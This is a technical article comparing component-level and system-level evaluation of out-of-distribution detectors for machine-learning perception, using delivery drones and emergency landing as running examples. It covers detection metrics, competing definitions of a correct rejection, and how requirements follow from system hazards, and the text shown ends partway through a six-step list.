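# Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detectors at Component Level and System Level

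## Out-of-distribution detectors and the systems they protect

An out-of-distribution detector is a program that runs alongside a machine-learning model and flags inputs unlike those in the model's training data. The system that uses the model can then discard the model's answer or switch to something safer. Inputs from the distribution that produced the training data are in-distribution, and all others are out-of-distribution (OOD). An OOD detector is one kind of monitor, the term engineers use for any check that accepts or rejects a model's inputs or outputs while the system is running. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits the name "out-of-distribution detection" to Hendrycks and Gimpel's *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016), which also showed how to score such detectors.

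### Why models fail on unfamiliar inputs

Developers train a model on a finite sample, which for an image classifier is a set of pictures with correct labels. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers until its answers match those labels. The developers then measure accuracy on pictures they held back from the same collection. Both sets therefore share one distribution, as Rahman, Corke and Dayoub (2021) point out in *Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception*, and the measured accuracy is a poor guide to how the model will perform when a robot meets conditions absent from both. Most classifiers also choose from a fixed list of labels, whatever the camera shows.

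These failures are harder to handle because the model's confidence often stays high when it is wrong. Most classifiers end with a softmax, which uses an exponential function to turn raw scores into probabilities that add up to one. With two classes, raw scores of 5 and 2 become probabilities of about 95% and 5%. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier for handwritten digits, its average confidence was 91%. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (2018) proves that a very common family of networks produces arbitrarily high confidence far enough from the training data. Because pixel values have an upper limit, a photograph can only be so far from the training data, so the proof explains the general tendency better than it predicts any one case.

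A more everyday cause is that training rewards a classifier only for telling its training classes apart. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a cat-and-dog classifier given a picture of an airplane. If the airplane happens to share a feature that separates cats from dogs, the classifier may confidently pick one of the two, although the airplane looks like neither.

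The airplane is a case of semantic shift, where the input shows something the model has no label for. In covariate shift, the inputs look different but their correct labels stay the same, so p(x) changes and p(y | x) does not, where x is the input and y the label. *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (Sinha, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) describes a delivery drone that flies at night with a vision model trained on daytime images. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) lists other causes of covariate shift, including blurred cameras, worn sensor mountings, and more fog or rain than the designers planned for. Researchers disagree on whether a detector should flag covariate shift.

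Sinha and colleagues note that a model can also do badly without a distribution shift, because some inputs from the training distribution are so rare that the finite training sample contains too few like them.

### Score and threshold

Almost every detector works in the same two steps. It computes a single number for the input, the score, and compares that number with a fixed threshold. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a widely scoped benchmark for image classifiers, write the rule as follows, with S for the score and λ for the threshold:

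- reject x as OOD if S(x) ≥ λ
- accept x as in-distribution if S(x) < λ

Some detectors give higher scores to familiar inputs than to unfamiliar ones, and negating these scores makes them consistent with those of other detectors. Lowering the threshold makes the detector reject more inputs, both familiar and unfamiliar.

A detector can compute its score from the raw input, for instance by compressing the image and rebuilding it with a second network trained on the same data as the model. A large rebuilding error suggests that the image is unfamiliar. A detector can also use the model's internal features, the values in its intermediate layers, and measure how far they are from those produced by training images. A third option is to use the model's output confidence and treat a low maximum probability as a warning, which is the baseline that Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed.

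In an invented example of the last of these, the score is one minus the top probability and the threshold is 0.5. A picture that gets probabilities of 0.97, 0.02 and 0.01 scores 0.03, so the detector accepts it. One that gets 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 scores 0.60, so the detector rejects it. This method works because confidence on OOD inputs, though often high, tends to be lower than on inputs the model classifies correctly, as Hendrycks and Gimpel found.

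However, none of these signals directly measures whether an input came from another distribution, as Li and colleagues stress. A blurry picture that could be either a cat or a dog gives low confidence even though it is in-distribution, while the airplane may give high confidence even though it is out-of-distribution. Methods that use internal features fail when the model never learned the feature that would have distinguished the out-of-distribution input.

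### From camera image to landing

A detector provides protection only as part of a larger system. Hodge and colleagues divide an autonomous system into four stages: sense, understand, decide and act. In a drone, a camera captures the scene, a perception model identifies what is in it, a planner chooses a course and low-level controllers drive the propellers. The detector usually sits next to the perception model. When it rejects an input, the system needs a fallback, such as stopping, landing, handing over to a person or switching to a simpler component.

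In *Certifying Emergency Landing for Safe Urban UAV*, Guerin, Delmas and Guiochet (2021) worked out such a design for a drone that carries emergency medical equipment, such as defibrillators, across a city. The drone weighs up to 7 kg and flies at about 120 metres. If outside services fail briefly, it hovers. If it loses communication permanently but can still navigate, it returns to base. If it can no longer navigate but can still control its path, it looks for a safe place to land. If that is impossible, it stops its engines and opens a parachute where it is.

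Suppose the drone can no longer tell where it is, and the sun is setting. The steps leading to an alarm start when the camera takes an image. The perception model gives each pixel one of eight labels, such as road, tree or building. The landing software then picks a zone away from everything labelled as road or car and passes that part of the image to the monitor.

The monitor reruns the same model on the patch about ten times, each time with a random selection of its internal units switched off. The score for each pixel is the average of the model's road values over those runs plus three standard deviations, so disagreement between runs raises the score. The threshold is 0.125, the chance of picking a given label at random from eight. With an average of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.01 (invented numbers again), the score is 0.08 and the pixel passes. With the same average and a standard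 deviation of 0.04, the score is 0.17, so the monitor raises the alarm even though the model's best guess is still "not road".

A decision module then rejects the zone and requests another. If there isn't enough time to try again safely, it ends the flight by parachute. Once a zone passes, the drone flies there and lands by parachute. The monitor checks only a patch of the image to save time. On a desktop graphics processor, it needed just under five seconds for a patch of 1024 by 1024 pixels and over a minute for the whole image.

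This monitor measures uncertainty about roads rather than unfamiliarity in general, though the mechanism is the same. Guerin and colleagues tried it on a sunset photograph from outside the training set, taken from a different height. The model clearly failed on the image. The monitor gave warnings over a large part of the road area that the model had overlooked, but it also missed many regions with roads. This was an initial test on two images, and it did not include a count of right and wrong decisions.

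### Counting right and wrong decisions

Counting requires a set of inputs for which the tester already knows the right decision. Each input then falls into one of four cells, which together make up the confusion table:

| | Detector rejects | Detector accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Input it should reject | True positive (TP) | False negative (FN), a missed case |
| Input it should accept | False positive (FP), a false alarm | True negative (TN) |

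Three ratios come straight from the table:

- Recall is the share of inputs to reject that the detector does reject: TP / (TP + FN).
- Precision is the share of its rejections that are right: TP / (TP + FP).
- The false alarm rate, also called the false positive rate, is the share of inputs to accept that it rejects: FP / (FP + TN).

If a detector should reject 100 of 1,000 images, and it rejects 90 of those and 45 of the other 900, its recall is 90%, its false alarm rate is 5% and its precision is 90 out of 135, or 67%. If there are instead 10,000 images, still with 100 that it should reject, recall and the false alarm rate stay the same, but there are 495 false alarms and precision falls to 15%. Precision therefore depends on how common bad inputs are, and they often make up a much larger proportion of a test set than of the inputs in a day of normal use.

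In *Evaluation of Runtime Monitoring for UAV Emergency Landing*, Guerin, Delmas and Guiochet (2022) tested several monitors on 70 aerial images. The monitors were meant to reject landing zones that actually contained a road, a car or a building. The simplest monitor ran the model again on each proposed zone at the camera's full resolution. It rejected 82% of the unsafe zones and 10.5% of the safe ones. When the team added artificial fog to the images, the same monitor rejected 66% of the unsafe zones and 20% of the safe ones.

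All three ratios are calculated at a single threshold. To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers plot recall against the false alarm rate for every possible threshold and take the area under the resulting curve, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). The AUROC is the chance that a random input to reject scores higher than a random input to accept. If two inputs to reject score 0.9 and 0.4, and three inputs to accept score 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the input to reject scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 83%. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. When Li and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs, a detector based on the network's internal features reached only 53.7%. The AUROC doesn't show how a detector performs at the one threshold it will use in service.

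A second common measure, usually reported as FPR95 or FPR@95, does fix a threshold. It is the false alarm rate when the threshold is set so that recall is 95%.

Authors differ on which class they call "positive", so the same metric name can refer to two different quantities. Zhang and colleagues treat OOD inputs as positive. So does *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026), where FPR95 is the share of familiar inputs that the detector wrongly flags. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026) treat familiar inputs as positive, so their FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that the detector lets through when it accepts 95% of the familiar ones.

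The difference is large in practice. On SSB-Hard, a difficult set of OOD images, Karmacharya and colleagues report an FPR95 of 83.8% for their detector on one of their two networks. With OOD inputs as the positive class, this means a recall of 16.2% at a false alarm rate of 5%. A reader who assumed the other convention would take it to mean a false alarm rate of 83.8% at 95% recall. That is a different point on the ROC curve, and one point cannot be calculated from the other without the curve.

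Swapping which class counts as positive doesn't change the AUROC, as Hendrycks and Gimpel show, because the detector still ranks each pair of familiar and OOD inputs in the same order. But it changes the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR). In their test of a digit classifier against a mix of OOD images, the AUROC was 91%, while the AUPR was 76% with the familiar digits as positive and 98% with the OOD images as positive. From here on, "positive" means an input that the detector should reject.

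### A distant bird and a nearby tree

In component-level evaluation, the tester runs the detector on a labelled dataset and examines only its decisions to accept or reject, mainly using a confusion table. System-level evaluation examines the safety and task performance of the whole machine, including its fallback. The two can give different results for a single image. In an example from Sinha and colleagues, a delivery drone's vision model may miss a distant bird of an unfamiliar breed, or it may miss a nearby tree.

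If the detector raises no alarm in either case, and the test set marks both images as ones to reject, the two errors lower component-level recall by the same amount. In flight, the drone whose detector missed the bird most likely carries on and delivers its parcel. An alarm there might have prevented the delivery and forced a landing, which is dangerous above a busy road. The drone whose detector missed the tree may hit it. A correct alarm would have helped only if it came early enough for the drone to stop or turn, since at high speed one missed image can make a collision unavoidable.

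## Deciding what the detector should separate

Testers must decide which inputs the detector should reject before they can fill in a confusion table. Sinha and colleagues note that researchers have no agreed definition of out-of-distribution data and often leave their own definition implicit. A tester can choose from at least four criteria for rejection, and a detector that is perfect by one can be poor by another. The detector could be expected to reject an input when it does not come from the training distribution, when the conditions are outside the system's specification, when the model is wrong, or when switching to the fallback is expected to turn out better than continuing.

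### Four definitions of a correct rejection

The most literal option is to reject inputs that do not come from the training distribution. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), who include the designers of the emergency-landing monitor, write D_ID for the set of all inputs from the same distribution as the training data. The ideal detector m is then:

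- m(x) = 0 (accept) if x is in D_ID
- m(x) = 1 (reject) otherwise

The model does not appear in this definition, so two different models with the same task and training data have the same ideal detector. The formula also treats the distribution as a region with an edge. If the training distribution and some other distribution can both produce the same image, no detector given only the image can always be right. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) therefore looks for cases in which detection is learnable, such as when a minimum distance separates the two distributions.

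Safety engineers more often start from the conditions under which the system is specified to work, which standards call the operational design domain (ODD). The ideal detector rejects an input whenever conditions fall outside the ODD. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) defines an ODD for a model that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The aircraft must be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles away and roll no more than 10 degrees to either side, with similar limits on its other angles. The runway must have distinctive markings and be fully visible, in clear daylight. Position and attitude sensors can check several of these conditions without using the image.

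Hodge and colleagues say that nobody can assume the safety guarantees hold outside the domain. For a car that can drive itself anywhere, the domain is the whole world, so under this definition the detector should never reject an input.

Guérin and colleagues themselves want the monitor to reject inputs on which the model is wrong. Let f be the model, X the set of possible inputs and Ω(x) the correct answer for x. The model scope D_f is the set of inputs on which f is correct, and the ideal monitor m_f accepts only those:

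- D_f = {x ∈ X | f(x) = Ω(x)}
- m_f(x) = 0 (accept) if x is in D_f
- m_f(x) = 1 (reject) otherwise

They call the rejected inputs out-of-model-scope (OMS). Different networks usually make different mistakes, so they have different scopes and need different ideal monitors. Other researchers have proposed much the same criterion. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective* (2022) proposes rejecting every image on which the model's prediction differs from what a person expects. *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (2024) describes a "model-specific" criterion by Averly and Chao, which uses the model's predictions to sort both new classes and changes in appearance.

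All three definitions leave out what happens after the rejection. A robot must always choose some action, as Sinha and colleagues point out, even when a monitor has just signalled that one of its models is unreliable. Once someone has put a value on the possible outcomes, a fourth rule follows. Let L be the loss from whatever happens next, x the input and s the rest of the situation, such as the drone's speed and what lies beneath it. The ideal detector rejects when

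- E[L | carry on, x, s] > E[L | fallback, x, s]

where E is the average over the ways events could go. Suppose that landing in an empty field costs 1 unit, for a late parcel and a trip to recover the drone, and that a collision costs 500. The drone should land if the chance of a collision is above 1 in 500, or 0.2%. Over a busy road, suppose that landing also has a 2% chance of hitting a car, at a cost of 5,000. Landing now costs 101 units on average, so the drone should keep going unless the chance of a collision is above about 20%. (All of these numbers are invented.) The forward camera could show the same picture in both places.

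### The rule when costs are fixed

Franc, Prusa and Paplham (2023), in *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection*, solved a simpler version of this problem, in which the costs depend only on whether the input is OOD and whether the system answers or rejects. Their rule uses these quantities:

- ε₁ is the cost of rejecting a familiar input.
- ε₂ is the cost of answering an OOD input, and ε₃ the cost of rejecting one.
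- π is the share of inputs that are OOD.
- r(x) is the expected loss from the model's answer if x is familiar.
- g(x) = p_O(x) / p_I(x) is how much more likely x is under the OOD distribution than under the familiar one.

Leaving out a factor common to both, answering costs (1 − π)·p_I(x)·r(x) + π·p_O(x)·ε₂, and rejecting costs (1 − π)·p_I(x)·ε₁ + π·p_O(x)·ε₃. Answering is cheaper when

- r(x) + (ε₂ − ε₃) · π/(1 − π) · g(x) < ε₁

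Suppose 1% of inputs are OOD, ε₁ = 0.2, ε₂ = 1 and ε₃ = 0, and a wrong answer on a familiar input has a loss of 1. An input with a 5% chance of error that is equally likely under both distributions scores 0.06, so the system should answer. If the same input were 20 times as likely under the OOD distribution, it would score 0.25 and the system should reject it. The system should also reject a very familiar input with g(x) = 0.1 and a 25% chance of error, which also scores 0.25. The best score therefore combines the risk of error with the evidence about distribution, and it reduces to the risk of error when there are no OOD inputs.

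Franc and colleagues concede that the costs are hard to set, because the losses often have different physical units. They offer a version without costs, which minimises errors on accepted familiar inputs while limiting how many familiar inputs the system rejects and how many OOD inputs it accepts. The optimal score combines the same two quantities. Neither version accounts for the difference between the field and the road, because the cost of a rejection is the same everywhere.

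### Where the training distribution ends

Guérin and colleagues brightened the test images of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and measured how often a standard image classifier was right. A brightness factor of 1 leaves the image unchanged.

| Brightness factor | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 93.7% |
| 2 | 80.4% |
| 3 | 55.2% |
| 4 | 37.9% |

These figures don't determine where "out" begins. One could call a set of images OOD when the model's accuracy on it falls below a chosen minimum. The images at factor 2 would then be in-distribution if the minimum were 80% and OOD if it were 90%. Guérin and colleagues consider this kind of definition less ambiguous, but it depends on the model and applies only to a set of images. It could help an operator notice that performance is falling over a week of flights, but it can't determine whether a single image is OOD.

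Human judgment doesn't settle which images are OOD either. One benchmark counts an image as OOD only if two annotators independently say so, but Guérin and colleagues object that an image that is hard for a person need not be hard for a network. They also cite Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, who found that even ordinary test images lie outside the region spanned by the training images. Guérin and colleagues conclude that only the training images themselves are certainly in-distribution.

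Researchers disagree about whether a change in appearance alone makes an image OOD. Yang, Zhou and Liu (2022), in *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection*, found that earlier work either left such images out of the test or treated them as OOD. They want detectors to tolerate these changes and flag only new content. Zhang and colleagues likewise count a blurry image of a dog as in-distribution, because a classifier should still recognise the dog. Researchers also disagree about adversarial attacks, which are deliberately manipulated images. Guérin and colleagues list them as one of three kinds of OOD data, while Dario and colleagues class them as in-distribution errors.

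New content is a matter of degree as well. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) compares the problem to the sorites paradox, which asks how many grains of sand make a heap. The paper sorts images by how far their content and appearance have shifted. Most detectors gained nearly 40% in AUROC between the smallest and largest shifts in content, so a tester can make the same detector look weak or strong by choosing how large a shift in content counts as new.

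Even with an agreed boundary, the images outside the distribution would not be the same as the images the model gets wrong. At a brightness factor of 2, a detector that rejected every image would discard 804 correct answers in every 1,000, along with 196 wrong ones. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) describes an image that a classifier still labelled correctly after a modest change in its appearance. The classifier's confidence was almost 100%, higher than on 99% of a set of OOD images. Three other detection scores (Energy, ViM and ReAct) ranked the image above only 83.7%, 61.6% and 61.4% of the OOD images, although neither the correct label nor the prediction had changed.

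Classifiers also make errors on familiar inputs. The CIFAR-10 classifier misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images. Those images are in-distribution by any definition, so moving the boundary between in-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs cannot remove these errors.

### Six decisions for one drone

A hypothetical delivery drone illustrates the differences. Its vision model learned from daytime images, some of them foggy. Its specification allows it to fly over one city, by day or night, if its camera works and visibility is at least a kilometre. The visibility limit is there so that other aircraft can see the drone. The drone's only fallback is to stop and come straight down. It has enough time to stop and, except where noted in the table, clear ground below. The evaluator knows what is actually in the scene.

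| Case | Training distribution | Operating domain | Model error | Better outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At night, the model correctly identifies a tree | Reject | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| On an ordinary day, it misses a nearby tree | Accept | Accept | Reject | Reject |
| By day, it misses a distant bird of an unfamiliar breed | Reject | Accept | Reject | Accept |
| In fog, with visibility of 800 metres, it labels everything correctly | Accept | Reject | Accept | Reject |
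| Over a busy motorway, the camera mount breaks and it mislabels blurred buildings far away | Reject | Reject | Reject | Accept |
| By day, it labels a crane straight ahead as sky, having no label for cranes | Reject | Accept | Reject | Reject |

The missed bird is again a harmless error. Over the motorway, the alarm is right by every other definition, but the drone should keep flying until it has crossed because its only fallback is to land among the cars. In the fog, the model's outputs are fine and the danger comes from elsewhere.

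A detector that perfectly identifies inputs from outside the training distribution would reject four of the six cases. Its recall is 3 out of 4, with one false alarm, when scored against model error, but 1 out of 3, with three false alarms, when scored against the better outcome. These cases were chosen because the definitions disagree on them. A detector following any of the four definitions would accept most images from an ordinary flight.

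### Whether existing detectors measure distribution at all

Li and colleagues take the literal definition as the goal and argue that the popular detectors are not designed for it. They consider detectors built on a classifier trained only on familiar classes, and argue separately against those that use the classifier's internal features and those that use its uncertainty.

A feature-based detector fails when the classifier never learned what sets a new input apart, as with the dogs in the previous section. That network reached 95% accuracy on its training classes without learning those differences. To estimate how common this problem is, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the features of both familiar and OOD images. They call it an "oracle" because a real detector would not have the OOD images in advance. Even the oracle could not fully separate the two groups on the difficult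 OOD sets. With the largest network they tried, trained on data from across the internet, its AUROC was still more than 5 percentage points below perfect. They call this shortfall irreducible, which is a little strong because a more flexible classifier might find differences that a linear one misses.

The features can also contain a lot of irrelevant information alongside what the detector needs. Li and colleagues tested the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input is from the nearest class average, adjusted for how much the features normally vary. When they kept only the feature directions that best separated familiar images from a particular OOD set, the AUROC rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But they needed OOD images to find those directions, and for one of the networks, the directions that worked best on one OOD set made detection worse on two others.

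Ambiguous familiar inputs, like the blurry cat or dog, are a common problem for uncertainty-based detectors. Many photographs in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, show several things at once. When Li and colleagues used these detectors to separate such photographs from OOD images, the AUROC was only about 60%. On pictures of striped textures, where the model was as confident as on familiar images, the detectors did about as well as guessing. Across 14 networks, with the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, the detectors accepted more than 60% of the OOD images on average.

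Li and colleagues also tested BART, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. With the same kind of threshold, the detectors accepted more than 95% of the sentence pairs from a different collection, SNLI. This is a clear failure if the detectors are meant to recognise data from another source. However, SNLI uses the same three labels, so the model may have answered many of those pairs correctly, in which case accepting them was right under the model-error definition. Similarly, an alarm on a crowded ImageNet photograph is false under the distribution definition, but correct under the model-error definition if the model picks the wrong label.

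The obvious remedies don't solve the problem. Li and colleagues added an "other" class to a classifier for keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of the new class. It worked for bottles and cans but not for hamsters and mice. They also trained a network to have low confidence on a large set of outliers. This improved detection on most of the sets with new classes, but reduced accuracy by over 10% on familiar classes with a changed appearance, which most users would want the network to handle.

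Another approach is to drop the classifier and model the density of the training data, p(x), directly. However, a low density under one distribution doesn't show that another distribution is more likely. In an example from Li and colleagues, familiar values form a bell curve around 0 and OOD values form one around 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the familiar data gives −2 and 2 the same density, although 2 is much more likely to be OOD. The AUROC of this perfect model works out to about 86%. Treating larger values as more suspicious gives 92%, but that requires knowing on which side the OOD values lie. The detector needs the ratio g(x) from the cost rule, which nobody can calculate without some assumption about what the OOD inputs will be like.

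A faulty test can also account for part of a poor result. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) found that the "OOD" set of one widely used benchmark included a class from the training data. Correcting this raised the AUROC from 32.6% to 91.1%. The paper describes its finding as complementary to that of Li and colleagues, whose benchmarks it describes as clean.

### Distribution as a stand-in for error

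Guérin and colleagues would say that even a perfect answer to Li and colleagues' question misses the purpose of a monitor, which they take to be stopping wrong answers from spreading through the system. Researchers adopted distribution as a proxy for error because they expected a model to do well on inputs like its training data and badly on others. When that expectation fails, the detector rejects correct answers on unfamiliar inputs and lets through wrong answers on familiar ones. In Guérin and colleagues' experiments, even a simulated perfect OOD detector missed some of the model's errors.

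A proxy is useful when the real quantity is hard to measure, but Guérin and colleagues argue that a model's errors are easy to measure, because a tester with labelled images can run the model and see which answers are wrong. Switching to out-of-model-scope detection doesn't require new detectors either. It differs from out-of-distribution detection in how testers score the results, and they can score the same detector both ways.

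This is a strong argument for changing the test, but it does less to improve the detector. If the cat-and-dog classifier is confident about an airplane, the detector still misses the case after a tester relabels it from "OOD" to "model error".

The definition is also less clear-cut than Guérin and colleagues suggest. At the highest brightness level, they wonder whether a washed-out picture of a dog should still count as a dog, and without an agreed answer there is no Ω(x) to compare the prediction with. The formula also depends on what counts as a correct prediction. For models that draw boxes around objects, testers usually count a box as correct if it overlaps the true one by at least 50%. Dario and colleagues required 70% for runways, which makes the model scope smaller even though the model is the same.

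Model error is also a proxy, because some errors, such as the missed bird, harm nobody. Sinha and colleagues suggest measuring a model's competence by performance on the task the system uses it for, such as how well the drone lands. By that standard, model error is a closer proxy than whether an input is in distribution.

### Three monitors for three kinds of input

Dario and colleagues don't choose between the first three definitions. They divide the space of all possible inputs into regions and assign a separate monitor to each source of trouble:

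- Inputs outside the operating domain are ODD violations. A monitor can usually catch these with fixed rules, often using data from other sensors, and engineers can verify such rules.
- Inputs inside the domain but outside the training distribution are OOD threats. The system ought to handle them, but the training data did not cover them well.
- Inputs inside the distribution that the model still gets wrong are in-distribution errors. A third monitor looks for signs of these in the model's internal features or its output.

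The monitors run in that order, and only the last needs the model to have processed the image. The OOD monitor may use only the input, for instance its brightness. Dario and colleagues insist on this because an unusual pattern in the model's features could mean either that the input is strange or that the model has misread a normal one. They therefore keep most published "OOD detectors" but reclassify them as monitors of model error. Li and colleagues made a similar observation about the same detectors but concluded that the field needs new ones.

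Dario and colleagues acknowledge that this picture relies on some simplifications. They draw the training distribution entirely inside the operating domain because developers normally collect data to match the specification. In principle, either the distribution or the domain can extend beyond the other. In their own runway data, only 7,868 of 12,212 training images (64%) met the specified limits on position and angle, and they removed the rest before training. They also draw the model scope inside the domain. A model can be right outside the domain, but they leave those cases out because such inputs should never reach the model. The model scope is theoretical, since drawing it would require the correct answer for every possible input. Some failures also have causes that are not visible in the input.

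Hodge and colleagues divide the space differently. They mark out the operating domain within the whole world, then the region of that domain that the model covers, which has gaps of its own. Their example is a system that reads traffic signs in a car for the European market. A Chinese sign is outside the domain. A rare European sign with few training images is inside the domain but outside the model's region. A European sign that the model failed to learn because of how its developers set up the training falls in a gap within that region. Hodge and colleagues call both European signs OOD with respect to the model, while Dario and colleagues would treat the second as an in-distribution error if the training data contained enough examples of it. The two teams could therefore report different OOD recall for the same detector and signs.

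### Where each position runs into difficulty

Guérin and colleagues' test is easy to apply to a public benchmark, or to labelled images with added fog or noise, because each altered copy inherits the original's label. But a month of footage from a drone fleet has no labels, and someone would have to inspect it frame by frame. The other definitions need less labelling. Flight logs show whether the drone stayed within its operating domain, and records of where and when the images were taken give at least a rough idea of whether they match the training data. When nobody has labelled the model's errors, using one of these definitions as a proxy is justified, provided that the tester checks it against real errors on a smaller, labelled sample.

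The disagreement over definitions almost disappears when inputs come from a new class. The correct answer is not on the model's list of labels, so every such input is both OOD and a model error, as Guérin and colleagues acknowledge. A tester can therefore count the errors on these inputs without further labelling, but still has to count the errors on the familiar images in the same test. Li and colleagues' criticism of the detectors also applies most strongly to new classes. Dario and colleagues would detect new classes with a monitor that uses only the input, but they admit that this is difficult because the monitor has to interpret what the image shows.

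Replacing the model has the opposite effect. If the training data and the specification stay the same, the correct decisions stay the same under the distribution and domain definitions, but the tester has to work them out again under the model-error definition. For example, a detector that rejects all 1,000 images in a set brightened by a factor of 2 has a precision of 19.6% with the old classifier. With a better classifier that gets 95% of these images right (an invented figure), the same detector's precision would fall to 5%. This is a reason to record the model's version with every such score. It also favours Dario and colleagues' separation, since only the monitor that reads the model's features or output has to be rebuilt.

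The hardest case for Guérin and colleagues is a correct answer that the system should still reject. In the fog example, their ideal monitor accepts the image because the model has labelled everything correctly. An airline or a regulator would want it rejected, because all the evidence that the system is safe comes from within the specified domain, and one correct answer outside that domain is no evidence that the next will be correct. Dario and colleagues handle this case well because their domain monitor rejects the image before the model processes it.

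However, rejecting the model's answer doesn't settle what the drone should do. If fog closes in over the motorway, the drone is outside its domain, but its only fallback is to land among the cars, which is more dangerous than flying on for a few seconds. A strict domain rule would still force it to land. The specification therefore has to define both the edge of the domain and what the drone should do there, for example by requiring it to turn back while there is still somewhere safe to land.

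## Setting requirements from the whole system

Whether a drone over a motorway should act on an alarm from its out-of-distribution detector depends on its speed, its other sensors and what lies below it. A labelled set of camera images includes none of this information. Sinha and colleagues therefore argue that roboticists should judge out-of-distribution data by its effect on the whole robot. Their position paper reports no experiments and relies on two imaginary examples, a delivery drone and a household robot. It describes what a detector would have to do, but gives no evidence that any existing detector can do it.

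### Shifted data and a model's competence

Distribution shift is one of the two ways Sinha and colleagues look at the problem. It suits questions about averages, such as how much accuracy a vision model loses at night. A shift can also be gradual. For example, a model that learned how a drone responds to commands can become dangerously inaccurate as the drone's motors wear out.

The other is functional uncertainty, which is uncertainty about where a particular model is competent, and so about which of its predictions to trust. A drone that may have to brake needs this kind of estimate because it must decide from only the latest few images.

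Even a good uncertainty estimate is not enough, because the same uncertainty can have very different effects on what the robot does. If the vision model can't distinguish a tree from a lamp post, an alarm is no help, because the planner steers around both. If the model gives a patch of the image a 95% chance of being sky and a 5% chance of being a cable, its uncertainty is low, but the planner may send the drone straight through the patch. Engineers therefore have to trace how each kind of error affects the planner's decisions and the drone's movements. One way is to replace the model's output with the correct one, leave everything else unchanged and check whether the drone would do anything different.

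Some evidence suggests that setting requirements from the whole system narrows the problem. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) reviews work by Dreossi and colleagues in which errors by a self-driving car's obstacle detector were a threat only at certain speeds and distances from other vehicles. Hodge and colleagues give an example of a useless alarm. A ground robot that learned to avoid collisions in buildings with white ceilings should work normally under black ceilings, but neural networks often become very uncertain there.

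### What other sensors and modules add

A robot usually has more information than its model receives as input, and Sinha and colleagues want monitors to use it. Suppose the vision model labels a crane as sky with high confidence. A detector based on confidence accepts the image, but a laser scanner measures a solid surface 40 metres ahead, which contradicts the label. Ferreira and colleagues describe a monitor that compares a model's labelled image with the shapes measured by a laser scanner. Another monitor runs an object detector on images from two cameras and treats a disagreement between the results as a sign that the detector has missed something.

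Cross-checks between modules don't always need extra hardware. An object should not keep appearing and disappearing from one video frame to the next, so a monitor can treat flickering as a sign of error. For the household robot, Sinha and colleagues suggest comparing the learned model's choice of grip with one calculated by an older method.

These checks work best for geometry. A laser scanner can show that something is there, but it can't check which speed limit is painted on a sign. A disagreement between the two sources also doesn't show which one is wrong.

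The benefit depends on whether the sources fail at different times. If a camera and a laser scanner each miss one obstacle in 100, and their misses are independent, both miss the same obstacle one time in 10,000. But if one obstacle in 500 is in fog thick enough to defeat both, they miss at least one in 500 together. (These rates are invented.)

### A decision, a flight and a fleet

Sinha and colleagues divide detection by timescale. For a single decision, the monitor must warn of an error before it causes a failure, and the system needs a safe way to respond.

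The inputs during a flight resemble one another. Developers usually train a vision model on shuffled images from many flights in different weather, but a single flight may have only one kind of weather. A shift that harms the model at the start may therefore last the whole flight. The monitor has to distinguish lasting errors from occasional ones that the system can tolerate, and engineers have to work out how many consecutive misses cause a failure.

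The robot's own behaviour can also cause a distribution shift. If developers collect data with a slow, cautious drone, a model of how other drones react may become dangerously inaccurate when the drone flies aggressively. A planner can therefore help prevent such shifts, for example by avoiding sharp manoeuvres where the training data are sparse, so that the drone needs its fallback less often.

Across a fleet and over months, detection helps to choose which data to keep, label and use for retraining. A small drone can't store everything it records. Saving data only after an accident would miss many model mistakes, because a reliable system rarely fails as a whole even if its models are often wrong. A false alarm takes up some storage and a few minutes of labelling, so the threshold for saving an image can be much lower than the threshold for landing. A detector that is unsuitable for triggering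 an emergency landing may still be good at finding images worth labelling.

### From a hazard to a requirement

For a simple machine, engineers can often write a safety requirement directly in terms of sensor measurements. Ferreira and colleagues give the example of a mobile industrial robot that must not collide with a person. A monitor compares the robot's braking distance with the laser-measured distance to the nearest obstacle.

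Requirements are harder to set for a car that should stop for pedestrians but only slow slightly for a moving vehicle. A laser alone can't distinguish the two, and stopping for everything would make the car almost unusable. A rule about raw camera pixels wouldn't work either, because no single pixel value means "pedestrian". The requirement therefore has to refer to the model that finds pedestrians. Ferreira and colleagues think the link between hazard analysis and such requirements is underdeveloped, and most work on monitors still uses the general goal of detecting when the model is wrong.

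An evaluator can make that link in six steps, shown here for the delivery drone:

1. List the hazards. The drone could fly into a crane, or it could come down on people or traffic.
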